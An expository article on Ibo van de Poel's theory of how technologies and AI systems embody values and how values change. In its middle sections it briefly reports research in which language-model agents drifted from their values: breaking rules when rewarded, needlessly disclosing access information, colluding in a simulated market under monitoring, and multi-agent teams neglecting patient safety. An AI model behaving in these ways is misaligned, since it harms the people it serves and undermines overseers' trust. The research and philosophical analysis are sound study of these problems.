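# Ibo van de Poel on embedding values in AI and on value change

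## Background: how a technology can embody a value

Ibo van de Poel is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. He studies whether a technology such as a dike, a web browser or an AI system can itself be safe or fair, how engineers can make it so, and what they should do when a society's values change during the technology's lifetime. According to TU Delft, he took a master's degree in philosophy of science, technology and society, with a preliminary exam in mechanical engineering, and then a doctorate in science and technology studies at the University of Twente. His 1998 dissertation was on the dynamics of technological development, according to ITU's *Ibo van de Poel*, from the UN's telecommunication agency. He came to Delft the same year and now holds the Antoni van Leeuwenhoek chair in ethics and technology. 4TU's *Ibo van de Poel*,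 from the federation of Dutch technical universities, also lists him as scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute.

### Designing for values

Van de Poel's work grew alongside value sensitive design, a practical method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and several colleagues began to develop it in the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which a design team repeats and lets inform one another. In conceptual investigations, the team works out whom the technology affects (including people who never use it), which values are at stake, and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, it uses social science methods such as interviews and observation to find out how people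 rank these values and whether they act as they say they do. In technical investigations, it studies how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or builds new mechanisms to support it.

An early trial of the method concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Friedman and several co-workers first set criteria for informed consent online. Users must learn of the likely harms and benefits and understand them, be competent, act freely, and have a clear chance to refuse. The team then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies over five years, starting in 1995. Cookie controls had improved, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither showed what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. So the team redesigned the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that listed each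 cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Clicking an entry opened the controls for that cookie. Trials of the new design showed that people whom a browser interrupts too often stop paying attention and accept or decline by rote, so the team added minimal distraction to its criteria.

A related approach at Delft is called design for values. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) uses the term to cover value sensitive design and similar approaches, such as privacy by design. Van de Poel's best-known tool within this approach is the values hierarchy, which he proposed in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). Values are too general to build from, so the designer translates each value into norms for the situation at hand, and each norm into requirements that an engineer can check. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design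 Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on one of his lectures, gives the example of housing for hens, where the value is animal welfare. One norm that serves this value is that a hen should have enough living space, which leads to requirements such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. A designer can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for.

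Designers first have to decide what the value means. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app that should respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control over one's data, the app needs screens where users can decide who sees what and later change those decisions. If privacy means that data go only where the norms of the setting allow, for example to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app.

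The hierarchy makes a designer's reasoning visible, so others can object to it. After the lecture on hen housing, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed the question matters and said his approach does not cover it. The hierarchy also does not settle whether hens fare well in a cage that meets the requirement. The required 450 square centimetres is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. A designer can complete every step from value to requirement and still produce something that does not serve the value. Judging whether a design has succeeded requires an account of what it means for a technology to embody a value, and some philosophers hold that no technology ever does.

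### The dispute over neutrality

Some philosophers defend the neutrality thesis, the view that people use technologies for good or bad ends but the technologies themselves have no moral value. The American gun lobby's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is the popular version. The most famous example against the thesis is the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 account of the parkways that the city builder Robert Moses laid out on Long Island. Winner claimed that Moses had the overpasses built too low for buses to pass under, in order to keep Black residents, few of whom owned cars, away from the beaches. Historians of technology have since disputed both Moses's motive and the overpasses' effect.

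In 2014 Kroes and Verbeek published the two positions back to back in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, defends neutrality. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, an endorsement that moves them to act. Pitt then invites Winner's supporters to find Moses's value in the overpass. On the drawings they can point to the clearance height, but that is a measurement like the depth of the roadbed, which nobody considers a prejudice. In the finished structure they will find bricks and pavement. Pitt puts more weight on another argument. Designers, managers, clients and builders all make decisions in producing an artifact, and each decision draws on somebody's values. Even if artifacts could hold values, they would hold so many that nobody could tell which were Moses's, and the claim that they hold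 values would be empty.

Van de Poel and Kroes reply to Pitt in the next chapter, *Can technology embody values?* They first narrow the question to whether designers can sometimes give a technology a moral value. Value sensitive design requires only this, and a few clear cases are enough to show it. They agree with Pitt that a merely physical object, considered apart from people, has no moral value. But a technical artifact is a physical object with a function, and it has that function only in relation to what people designed it to do. Its value can depend on such relations too. For example, a mother's wedding ring is precious for its own sake, even though its value comes from its having been hers.

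This refutes Pitt's argument that we find no values when we inspect the bricks. We can't find a knife's function by inspecting its steel either, yet knives have functions. His argument from the number of people who make decisions about a technology is harder to dismiss. Van de Poel and Kroes ask what the designers designed a thing for, which excludes most of the private motives that Pitt counts. But if the designers disagreed about their aims, that question may have no clear answer.

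For the sake of argument, van de Poel and Kroes accept Winner's version of the Long Island story, and they conclude that such overpasses would embody racism. Moses's motive alone would not be enough. If the overpasses had been too high to stop a bus, people would have reason to condemn Moses but not the overpasses.

### Value as a reason

Much of this disagreement depends on what a value is. If values are endorsements, as Pitt holds, only people can have them, and the neutrality thesis is true almost by definition. Friedman and her colleagues also tie values to people's attitudes, defining a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Van de Poel rejects this approach. He notes in his 2024 chapter that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but this does not make discrimination valuable.

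In a 2020 paper on AI systems, van de Poel explains value in terms of normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. If something is valuable, there are normative reasons to respond to it favourably, for example by admiring, protecting or using it. A beautiful painting gives people reason to admire it, even if every visitor walks past. People can fail to value what is valuable, and they can value things for bad reasons or for none.

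A thing's value gives people reasons to treat it favourably, but a reason to treat something favourably does not show that the thing has value. Suppose Anna has promised to give Ben a vase tomorrow. She now has a reason to guard it against theft, which is a favourable response. But her reason comes from the promise, and it would be just as strong if the vase were ugly and worthless. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem. To show that a thing embodies a value, one has to find reasons that originate in the thing itself.

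Van de Poel uses this requirement to choose among possible tests of a design. By 2020 a European Union expert group and the engineers' association IEEE had both published lists of values that AI should respect, and he wanted to know how anyone could tell whether a given system did so. The requirement rules out testing for the intended value, which is the value the designers aim at. Designers can aim at safety and build something dangerous. Any credit for their aim belongs to them, so the reason for approval lies outside the object, as it does with the promise.

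One could look instead at the realized value, the value that results in practice. But nobody can know it until the system is in operation, when it is too late to prevent harm. This approach also runs into the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. Van de Poel imagines a self-driving car accident that kills several people. The accident alone does not show that the car was unsafe, because a freak circumstance or someone's misuse may have caused it. The reason for disapproval would then again lie outside the car. Likewise, good outcomes may result more from careful users or luck than from the machine.

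### The definition and three test cases

What remains is the embodied value: the value a design serves, because its designers made it to, when people use it properly. Van de Poel and Kroes gave the definition in 2014, and van de Poel restated it in 2020 as two conditions with a link between them. An artifact *x* embodies a value *V* if:

- designers designed *x* for *V*;
- the use of *x* is conducive to *V*; and
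- the use of *x* is conducive to *V* because they designed it for *V*.

Designing something for a value means, at a minimum, trying to make it able to serve that value. An artifact is "conducive" to a value if using it properly, in suitable circumstances, serves that value. Proper use follows the artifact's use plan, which is the plan, written down or not, by which a user gets the artifact to fulfil its function. Van de Poel takes this notion from the philosophers Houkes and Vermaas. The causal link excludes coincidence. If engineers add safety features that do nothing, and the machine turns out safe for an unrelated reason, it does not embody safety. The definition covers single artifacts, so AI systems, which also contain people and rules, need a wider one.

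A sea dike meets the whole definition and so embodies the value of safety. Engineers design dikes to protect the land behind them from flooding, following design requirements and legal norms based on that value. If the dike holds, it protects people because of that design.

A bread knife does not embody the disvalue of killing, even though it can kill and its use is therefore, in a sense, conducive to killing. Nobody designed it for killing, and killing is not part of its use plan, so it fails the design condition. Van de Poel argues that without this condition, artifacts would embody far too many values, one for every use or misuse that anybody could devise. In their 2014 chapter, he and Kroes also argue that an ordinary knife does not embody health. Cutting bread may contribute to someone's health, but health is neither the knife's function nor what its makers designed it for.

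The badly designed pacemaker is the reverse of the bread knife. Its makers designed it for human well-being, so it meets the design condition. But it fails the condition on use because its bad design keeps it from contributing to well-being. It therefore does not embody that value, even if its makers' intentions were admirable.

Van de Poel and Kroes originally offered their conditions as sufficient and left open whether they were also necessary. Sufficient conditions are enough to show that the dike embodies a value, but failing a condition shows that the knife and the pacemaker lack a value only if that condition is necessary. In 2020, van de Poel wrote that both conditions must be met, which is a stronger claim and easier to attack.

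A technology that embodies a value may fail to bring it about in practice. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, but on a racetrack, where drivers try to take it as fast as they can, it will not make anyone safer. According to van de Poel and Kroes, the bump still embodies safety there because of its designed features, but whether it brings safety about depends on the setting.

Embodied value is hard to observe. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest testing what happens when people use the artifact properly, but they see two weaknesses in this test. Proper use may realize different values in different places, and designers could easily pass the test by prescribing a form of proper use that no real user will follow. The theory is meant to help people check designs, so the lack of a reliable test is a serious gap. Ten years later, van de Poel wrote in his 2024 chapter that there were still no good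 methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended.

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2021), Klenk argues that defining embodied values in terms of designers' intentions makes those values hard to know. He proposes looking instead at affordances, the actions that an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances. Van de Poel argues against dropping intentions on the grounds that a bread knife would then embody killing. This objection works against a theory that counts every possible use, but it has less force against Klenk's, because a bread knife on a kitchen counter makes slicing much more likely and murder hardly more likely.

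Klenk also objects that an account based on function and intention does not allow the values in a technology to change. Early methods of designing for values also treated values as fixed. In 2018 van de Poel won a European Research Council grant to develop a theory of how values change.

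## AI systems as people, rules and machines together

The fairness of an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud depends partly on what officials do with its results, whereas a dike can hold back the sea without anybody operating it. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, point out that designers must first choose among several fairness metrics, which are numerical tests of how an algorithm treats people, and that these metrics conflict. To choose, designers need to know which injustices are likely in this setting and who most needs protection. Even with a well-chosen metric, fair decisions also depend on whether civil servants are free to depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about not accusing innocent people, and whether citizens can object, add evidence and appeal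 to someone independent.

Philosophers of technology call such an arrangement a sociotechnical system, meaning one that needs people and social rules, as well as hardware and software, to work properly. In his 2020 paper, van de Poel extended the definition of embodied value from single artifacts to such systems. He took three components of these systems from earlier work (technical artifacts, human agents and institutions) and added two that set AI systems apart (artificial agents and technical norms).

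### The five components

The earlier definition applies unchanged to technical artifacts, such as the computers in the welfare office. They can embody values but cannot embed them in anything else, because embedding requires intentions, which artifacts lack.

People have values and can embed them in the things they design, but van de Poel considers it a category mistake to say that a person embodies a value, since nobody designed the person. People take part in the system as users, operators and designers, and they bring their own values to it. They can therefore undermine the designers' plans, for example when a caseworker ignores a rule that protects claimants. But a caseworker can also notice a situation the rules don't cover and improvise.

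Van de Poel uses "institution" to mean a social rule, written or unwritten, rather than an organisation. His example is the Dutch rule that car drivers must drive on the right or the police will fine them. People made this rule for the sake of traffic safety, and traffic is safer if all drivers follow it in normal conditions. The rule therefore embodies safety much as the dike does, except that the test is what happens when everyone follows it. A rule can also embody a value without a fine. For example, residents who greet their neighbours only because others expect it are following a norm that embodies politeness. Nobody deliberately drafted that norm, so van de Poel has to count implicit design as design. He also allows that a rule can embody a value but fail to realize it because hardly anyone obeys.

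An artificial agent is a computer or robot system that acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. A welfare algorithm that applies a fixed formula is an artifact, but one that keeps learning from new cases is closer to an artificial agent. Engineers design artificial agents, so these agents can embody values. Van de Poel denies that they have intentions, a view he acknowledges is controversial, and concludes that they cannot embed values in other things. If one AI agent writes the rules for another, any value those rules embody must come from the people who set the first agent to work.

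Technical norms are rules in code that regulate artificial agents as institutions regulate people. In the simulated market of *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, software monitors AI agents for collusion, places suspects under review and penalises offenders. A technical norm embodies a value if people designed it for that value and carrying it out in the system serves that value. Agents can also pick up norms from their surroundings or from one another, but no human designed those norms, so they embody no values, even if they are useful. Human drivers can break traffic laws, but programmers can in principle write norms that artificial agents never break. They may prefer not to write such norms, because obeying the law often requires interpretation.

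The distinction between institutions and technical norms was clearer in 2020 than it is now. Van de Poel wrote that artificial agents cannot directly follow social rules, so programmers have to translate those rules into code. Agents built on language models take instructions in ordinary English, so the same written rule can now apply to both a clerk and a machine. Such an instruction constrains an agent less reliably than code can, because the agent may misread or disregard it.

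### How an agent can lose a value

Because artificial agents adapt, they can serve a value in circumstances their designers did not foresee. But an agent that originally embodied a value can also adapt so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances, which van de Poel calls disembodying the value.

The risk that an AI system will drift from its values as it learns depends on how designers built those values in. Van de Poel analyses this using a classification by the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent behaves according to certain values because programmers made it behave that way. Because it may drift from them if it learns, van de Poel recommends that designers either restrict how it can adapt or monitor it and redesign it when necessary. An explicit ethical agent represents values and can reason about them, so designers might find it easier to prevent such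 drift, and the agent might work out what a value requires in a new situation. But an explicit agent does not necessarily embody any values. Designers who build in an ethical theory from the top down usually embed some values, while an agent that acquires its values from its environment starts with none and may learn bad ones.

Recent experiments confirm the risk of disembodying and give little support to the hope that explicit agents will resist it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave language-model agents a memory of past successes and failures. Some models behaved unsafely in this test with the memory, but none did without it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes initially aligned agents that drifted out of alignment when breaking the rules was repeatedly rewarded, and examines how such behaviour spreads between agents. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that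 revise their own setup with paired agents that do not. In one pair, the self-revising agent disclosed access information unnecessarily, while its counterpart did not.

Language models can discuss the values that their developers trained into them, so they could generously be called explicit ethical agents. Being able to reason about a value did not stop them from losing it. However, the researchers designed these tests to bring out drift, while van de Poel's definition concerns normal circumstances. The experiments show that agents can disembody values, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

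### Values in the whole system

Hardly anyone designs a whole welfare system or a whole AI system. Such systems grow out of older ones, part by part. Few of them would therefore embody any value under the simplest extension of the definition to whole systems, which is that a system embodies a value *V* if it is conducive to *V* because people designed the system for *V*. "Conducive" would mean that *V* results when the people and artificial agents in the system follow all the relevant institutions and technical norms.

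Van de Poel considers asking only that people designed some of the components for *V*. This would be too lenient. An agency could add a fairness checklist that changed nothing, and if its decisions happened to be fair for other reasons, the system would still pass. So he keeps the causal link and attaches it to the components:

- A system *S* embodies a value *V* if *S* is conducive to *V* because of those components of *S* that people designed for *V*.

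A system can embody a value even if some of its components do not and the people in it do not personally care about that value. Suppose the welfare algorithm flags many innocent claimants, but a caseworker must hear each of them and look at new evidence before deciding, and an independent body can overturn the decision. If legislators designed these procedures for fairness, and the procedures do correct the errors, the system embodies fairness even though the algorithm does not. An agency can therefore make an existing system fair by redesigning a few of its parts. An algorithm that passes its fairness metric can also be part of an unfair system.

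Informal rules make van de Poel's definition harder to apply. Kudina and van de Poel suggest that culture may itself be an informal institution. For example, the law might allow caseworkers to overrule the algorithm while everyone in the office expects them not to. An assessor is supposed to ask what happens when people follow the relevant rules, but here the rules conflict. The system may well embody fairness if caseworkers follow the law, but may not if they follow office custom. The definition does not settle which rule the assessor should assume they follow.

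Van de Poel thinks institutions are often the best components to redesign, because they regulate how people deal with one another and with the technology. Technical norms similarly regulate artificial agents. He therefore suggests that designers who want an AI system to embody a value should concentrate on its technical norms rather than only on the agents. In the welfare system, for example, the software could refuse to stop any payment until a person had reviewed the case, whatever the algorithm had learned. Van de Poel also considers making some norms unchangeable, so that the system cannot lose the corresponding values as it evolves. The drawback is that agents would have to follow such a norm even when breaking it would be right. He calls this a tentative lesson and adds that people must continue to monitor and redesign the system, a point he later developed into a case for human control.

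### Harm that nobody intended

Van de Poel considers a company that designs a recommender system, software that selects what users see next, to serve its customers. The system also steadily encourages filter bubbles and echo chambers, and so contributes to untruth. By his definition it does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it to have that effect. He admits that this conclusion might seem mistaken.

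Van de Poel answers that people go on designing a technology after its launch. Engineers alter it, and users redesign it when they develop a new way of using it and pass that on to others. Once a harm occurs systematically, the designers and users have a duty to avoid it even if nobody intends it, and hence to design for the opposite value. Van de Poel would say that the recommender fails to embody certain positive values, rather than that it embodies untruth.

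But a toaster also fails to embody truthfulness. The recommender differs because its makers ought to redesign it, and that duty is a fact about the makers. The case begins to resemble the promised vase, where the reason for guarding the object came from outside it. Van de Poel also leaves open how much harm, or how much knowledge of it, creates the duty. A company that knows for years that its recommender spreads falsehoods, and keeps it running for profit, still has not designed it for untruth.

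Klenk's affordance account avoids this difficulty because it leaves out the designers' intentions. An artifact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. A recommender that makes it much easier to spread falsehoods embodies a disvalue, whatever its makers wanted. Klenk also objects that if intentions matter, an exact copy of a product, made by a second manufacturer with different aims, may embody different values from the original, which he finds counterintuitive. Van de Poel accepts a version of this result. He treats an artifact as a physical structure together with a use plan, so identical structures with different use plans can embody different values.

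Klenk's own account has the odd result, in marginal cases, that a spoon affords killing, because, as he notes, a sufficiently patient murderer could kill with one. Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, considers Klenk's version insufficient and proposes grading affordances by their force. A spoon would then score very low for killing, while a recommender that shows falsehoods to millions of people could score high for spreading them. Such grading would suit an auditor, who can measure what a system does more easily than what a company intended. Van de Poel's definition is more useful for telling designers what they are responsible for.

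### Whether anyone can put values into AI

Critics writing in the journal *AI & Society* deny that anyone can embed values in AI. They argue that code cannot contain a value, because code is a string of ones and zeros and a value is a social notion whose interpretation changes over time. They accept that values belong to AI if "AI" means the whole sociotechnical system, but only because people attribute values to that system. In their view, technology and society produce each other, and the word "embedding" wrongly suggests that values are fixed things that designers insert.

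One of their examples is a social network advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. It was deliberately gender-neutral, yet fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers bid more to reach younger women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more. The bias resulted from an auction, the advertisers' budgets and ideas about who buys things, and the critics conclude that it was not in the code.

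Van de Poel can accept this example, since he too looks for values in the system as a whole. But the critics define values as what people consider important, a definition he rejects. If there are reasons to treat women looking for work fairly, whether or not anybody cares, then people do not create the value of fairness by attributing it to something.

The critics' example of the Iron Dome, Israel's AI-based missile defence, is harder for Van de Poel to explain. The system protects lives until its opponents find a tactic that gets missiles through, and the critics ask what has happened to the embodied value. He could reply that the system still embodies protection and merely fails to realize it, like the speed bump on the racetrack. But if the new tactic becomes the usual one, the system no longer protects people under normal circumstances. It has then lost the value, but it has not disembodied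 it, because it did not adapt. He has no term for a value that a system loses because the world around it has changed.

In their 2024 article, Kudina and van de Poel accept part of the objection. They hold that values guide people in difficult situations and also arise from the practices in which people use technology. If so, the meaning of a value may shift between when engineers design for it and when someone checks the result.

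### Rules and roles in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support that van de Poel lacked in 2020 for his advice to look beyond the single agent. The researchers gave the same programming tasks to one AI agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each setup about 30 times.

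In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to choose between them. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. The other task was a news recommender that had to keep misinformation out of its top 50 articles while attracting many views. Teams fell short of single agents by 12 to 17 points with four of the models, but by 3 with Mythos Preview. An operator could not have predicted either result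 from the model's behaviour on its own.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program or notice that it was harming patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though the link was weaker on the recommender task.

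The researchers then changed the teams' rules and roles while keeping the models the same. Requiring a reviewer to approve each piece of work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not help on the sepsis task. The best remedy gave one coder authority over the safety of the whole program, including the power to change the others' files, and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level and the recommender teams close to it, except with one model. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams clearly scored lower on ethics than a single agent, and adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's.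 The gaps were smaller with most of the other models.

These results support van de Poel's main point, since the same model produced much safer or more dangerous programs depending on how the researchers organised the team. They give less support to his suggestion about technical norms, because compulsory review, the closest thing in the study to a rule that agents could not get around, did not reliably work. The successful remedy relied on a role and a document, both of which depend on agents that understand safety and act on it, so designers still have to put values into the agents. The study covers only Claude models, and it judges success against the behaviour of a single agent, which may not strike the right balance.

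### Checking whether a value is there

Srinivasan and colleagues could measure safety because they had patient records that showed who had sepsis. A welfare office has no comparable records showing which decisions were fair. Van de Poel, James Hutton and Pieter Desmet have a new project on this lack of good tests. According to Delft Design for Values' *NWO Funding Awarded for Moral Experiences and Design for Values*, they won a grant for it in the 2025 round of a competition run by NWO, the Dutch research council. They will study "techno-moral experience", their term for how people affected by a technology experience it emotionally and morally. They plan to use the concept to improve existing design methods, try these out in real design projects and produce a toolkit for designers. On Van de Poel's own theory, such experiences are limited as evidence, because people can approve of things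 that are not valuable. For example, a claimant may feel fairly treated by a biased system because she never sees how it treats anyone else.

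## How values change and how designs can allow for it

A system can serve the values its designers intended and still be the wrong system thirty years later if society's values change. Power grids and gas networks last for decades, but methods such as value sensitive design usually fix the relevant values at the start. Van de Poel received 2.5 million euros over five years to work on this problem, which funded three doctoral students and two postdocs, according to TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*. The project, ValueChange, studied changes over time in which values a society holds, what they mean, and how much they weigh. Its main cases were energy systems, household robots and voice assistants, according to *Design for changing values* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results.

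The internet is one of van de Poel's examples. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded in Technical Developments?* (2019) says that the internet's early developers wanted to keep everything that anyone posted. That simplifies the history, since web pages often vanish when nobody maintains them. But people did discover that anyone who searched for their name could still find old information about them. A teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo with alcohol bottles in it. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people could, in some cases, make Google remove such links from the results for their names. Google then had to fit this "right to be forgotten" into a system that hadn't been designed for it.

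### Five kinds of value change

Van de Poel proposed a classification of value change in *Design for value change* (2018). The project used it again in a white paper for designers, published with the Delft Design for Values Institute's *How to deal with value change as a designer/engineer?* (2023). Most of the examples below come from *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin, 2021) and *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), an article based on the white paper.

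- A new value emerges. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. Designers of steamboats worried little about safety until several boilers exploded. Health became relevant to wind turbines when studies found that their noise made some neighbours ill.
- Values change in priority. Car designers at first concentrated on protecting the people inside the car, and later gave more weight to pedestrians.
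- A value changes in meaning. Privacy used to mean mainly a space of one's own, and now people often use the word for control over their data.
- A value changes in specification, meaning the norms and requirements that designers derive from it. Engineers once took safety in a refrigerator to require a coolant that could not burn, so they chose CFCs. After governments banned CFCs for damaging the ozone layer, engineers returned to flammable coolants and required only a low risk of explosion. Modern refrigerators contain far less coolant, which made this acceptable.

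The kinds of value change overlap. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that the shift towards pedestrians could also count as a new specification of safety. Designers also can't tell from the kind of change how much work it will require. Van Der Weij and colleagues class the EU's ban on battery cages as only a respecification of animal welfare, yet it made the whole product illegal.

### How a technology can change a value

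The classification does not explain why values change. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) offer an explanation based on the work of John Dewey, an American pragmatist philosopher who treated ideas as tools for dealing with problems. They define values as "evaluative devices" that people carry over from earlier experiences and partly share with the rest of society. People use values to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it, work out a response, tell whether they have solved the problem and justify their choice to others.

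Value change starts when a technology creates what Dewey calls an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. Their immediate reaction conflicts with the values they already hold, and this leads them to inquire. They try out their existing values as hypotheses, work out what the problem is, act on a possible solution and see whether it resolves the situation. In doing so, they may reinterpret a value or arrive at a new one.

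Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera that appeared in 2013, went through these steps. Google understood privacy as control over one's information and promised wearers this control. People nearby had no such control and could not see whether the camera was running. Some felt uneasy sitting across a dinner table from a wearer even when the camera was off. Commentators announced the end of privacy, but the public debate produced new ideas of what privacy involves, such as strangers leaving each other alone in shared spaces.

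Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three outcomes of an inquiry. In their example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread, and Jane is much hungrier. She wants them all, remembers that she ought to share, and concludes that in this case a just division gives her three. If she applies this new reading of justice only to this lunch, the outcome is value dynamism. If many people reach similar conclusions in many situations, society may come to understand justice as distribution according to need rather than in equal shares, which is value adaptation. In value emergence, none of the existing values helps, and people develop a new one. In a society that had no idea of justice, repeated quarrels over food might lead people to try sharing, and eventually to value it in general.

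Van de Poel and Kudina argue that people can recognise a problem without already holding some value, because unease comes before values. For example, a hungry person who gets no bread can be angry without having any idea of justice.

Real cases are harder to classify. Van de Poel and Kudina class the right to be forgotten as adaptation but concede that one could argue for either of the other two types. Britain, for example, had since 1974 allowed some old criminal convictions to be disregarded. They class sustainability as emergence, although the term dates from 1713, when it referred to replanting German forests.

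The theory relies heavily on unease. A technology can create a bad situation whatever anyone thinks of it, but only people who feel that something is wrong will start an inquiry. A welfare claimant who never sees how a biased system treats others has nothing to feel uneasy about. Unease can also fade because people get used to a thing. If everyone stopped minding hidden cameras, the situation would be settled without anyone having solved the problem. Van de Poel and Kudina hold that success depends largely on the external world rather than on people's beliefs. This test works well for a polluted river, but it is less clear what in the external world would show that a society had been wrong to stop caring about cameras.

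### Explainability

Van de Poel's main example from AI is explainability, which he discusses in his summary of the article, *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022). In older software, programmers wrote the rules and could look up why a program had rejected an application. A machine-learning system extracts patterns from data, and even its makers often cannot say why it reached a particular result.

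Suppose such a system flags a welfare claimant for possible fraud. It may be accurate overall and pass its fairness metric, but the claimant does not know what to contest, and the caseworker cannot tell her. The agency's measures of accuracy and fairness do not capture this problem. On the pragmatist theory, people who met it in many settings identified it as opacity and began to demand systems whose results someone could explain. By 2019 the EU's expert group on AI had made "explicability" one of its four ethical principles.

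Van de Poel is right to call explainability only a "somewhat" new value. Courts and officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before machine learning, so it could equally be an adaptation of an older value. One could also object that explainability is merely a means of holding someone to account, but Dewey would have rejected the contrast between means and ends, because he thought every end is also a means to something further. Designers still need to remember what explainability is for, because a system that produces fluent explanations unrelated to how it reached its results would leave the claimant no better able to contest those results.

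### Tracing values in energy research

De Wildt and colleagues looked for all five kinds of value change in scientific articles about energy. They took titles, keywords and abstracts from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and their set on nuclear energy alone held 21,731 articles. Counting a word like "privacy" would have missed many relevant articles. For example, one article on smart electricity meters explains how to combine the readings of many households, which is a recognised way to protect privacy, but the word "privacy" doesn't appear in its title, keywords or abstract.

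The researchers therefore used topic models, programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They steered each group towards a value by supplying anchor words, such as "sustainable" and "renewable" for sustainability. Then they calculated the share of each year's articles that addressed each value, and tested one hypothesis for each kind of change.

Articles on energy policy were already addressing sustainability in the 1970s, a decade earlier than the researchers had expected and well before authors used the word. By 2020 more than 40% of the articles addressed it. For most energy technologies, authors discussed efficiency and economic viability first, safety and security generally later, and justice only in the last decade. In the articles on nuclear energy, economic viability was the leading value until the late 1980s, when safety began to catch up.

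The results for meaning and specification were less expected. De Wildt and colleagues had predicted that authors would increasingly understand privacy in terms of information. Articles on the privacy of communications did become more common, but all eight meanings of privacy that the study tracked remained in use. Similarly, nuclear engineers began writing in the late 1980s about passive safety, in which natural forces such as gravity help shut a reactor down, but they also kept writing about active systems, which depend on operators or electrical controls. So a designer who adopts the new meaning of a value cannot assume that the old one has fallen out of use.

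These figures show what academics wrote about, which is not the same as what they or anyone else valued. More articles on safety may mean that safety matters more, or that engineers have found more ways to improve it. The figures also can't establish causes. Construction of new reactors slowed as safety gained attention, but some historians think that orders in the United States had mostly stopped before safety became the main worry. The early data are also sparse. Coal power is much older than the 1970s, but few of the articles on it were published before then.

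Another problem is that researchers choose the anchor words with today's understanding of a value in mind. The model could therefore count a 1970s article under sustainability even if its author recommended renewable energy only because oil had become expensive. De Wildt and colleagues recommend combining the method with closer reading of the sources. They also say it is better suited to tracing the values a society holds than the values it ought to hold.

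### Designing for values that may change

The order in which values appeared is a problem for designers. TU Delft's *From energy justice framework to claims of injustice* points out that researchers usually turn to values such as justice when a technology is already in mass production and few design options remain. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend starting earlier, for example by writing scenarios. The writer describes current morality, then imagines what controversies the technology might start and how people might resolve them. Designers can also test prototypes on a small scale and keep monitoring values after the launch. But some changes result from experiences that nobody can have until the technology is in wide use, so the design itself needs to allow for them.

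An adaptable design is one that people can alter later, such as software with settings that users can change. Van de Poel suggests building AI systems this way so that their operators can adjust them to new values. Adaptability costs money, which is wasted if the values stay the same. It also allows people to remove values, since a setting that lets a company strengthen privacy will usually let it weaken privacy too. Van de Poel's earlier suggestion of making some technical norms unchangeable would prevent this, but the system would then not be adaptable where those norms apply.

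Flexibility in use means that people can use a product in different ways without changing the product itself. For instance, a thermostat with manual controls lets a household that has come to care about sustainability turn the heating down. But the outcome depends on the user, who can just as easily turn it up.

A technically robust product keeps working when circumstances change, as a building does if its energy use stays stable while the climate warms. Designers may achieve this by removing adjustable parts and narrowing the range of uses, which makes the product harder to adapt when values change. A value-robust design, by contrast, still does reasonably well if people come to rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently.

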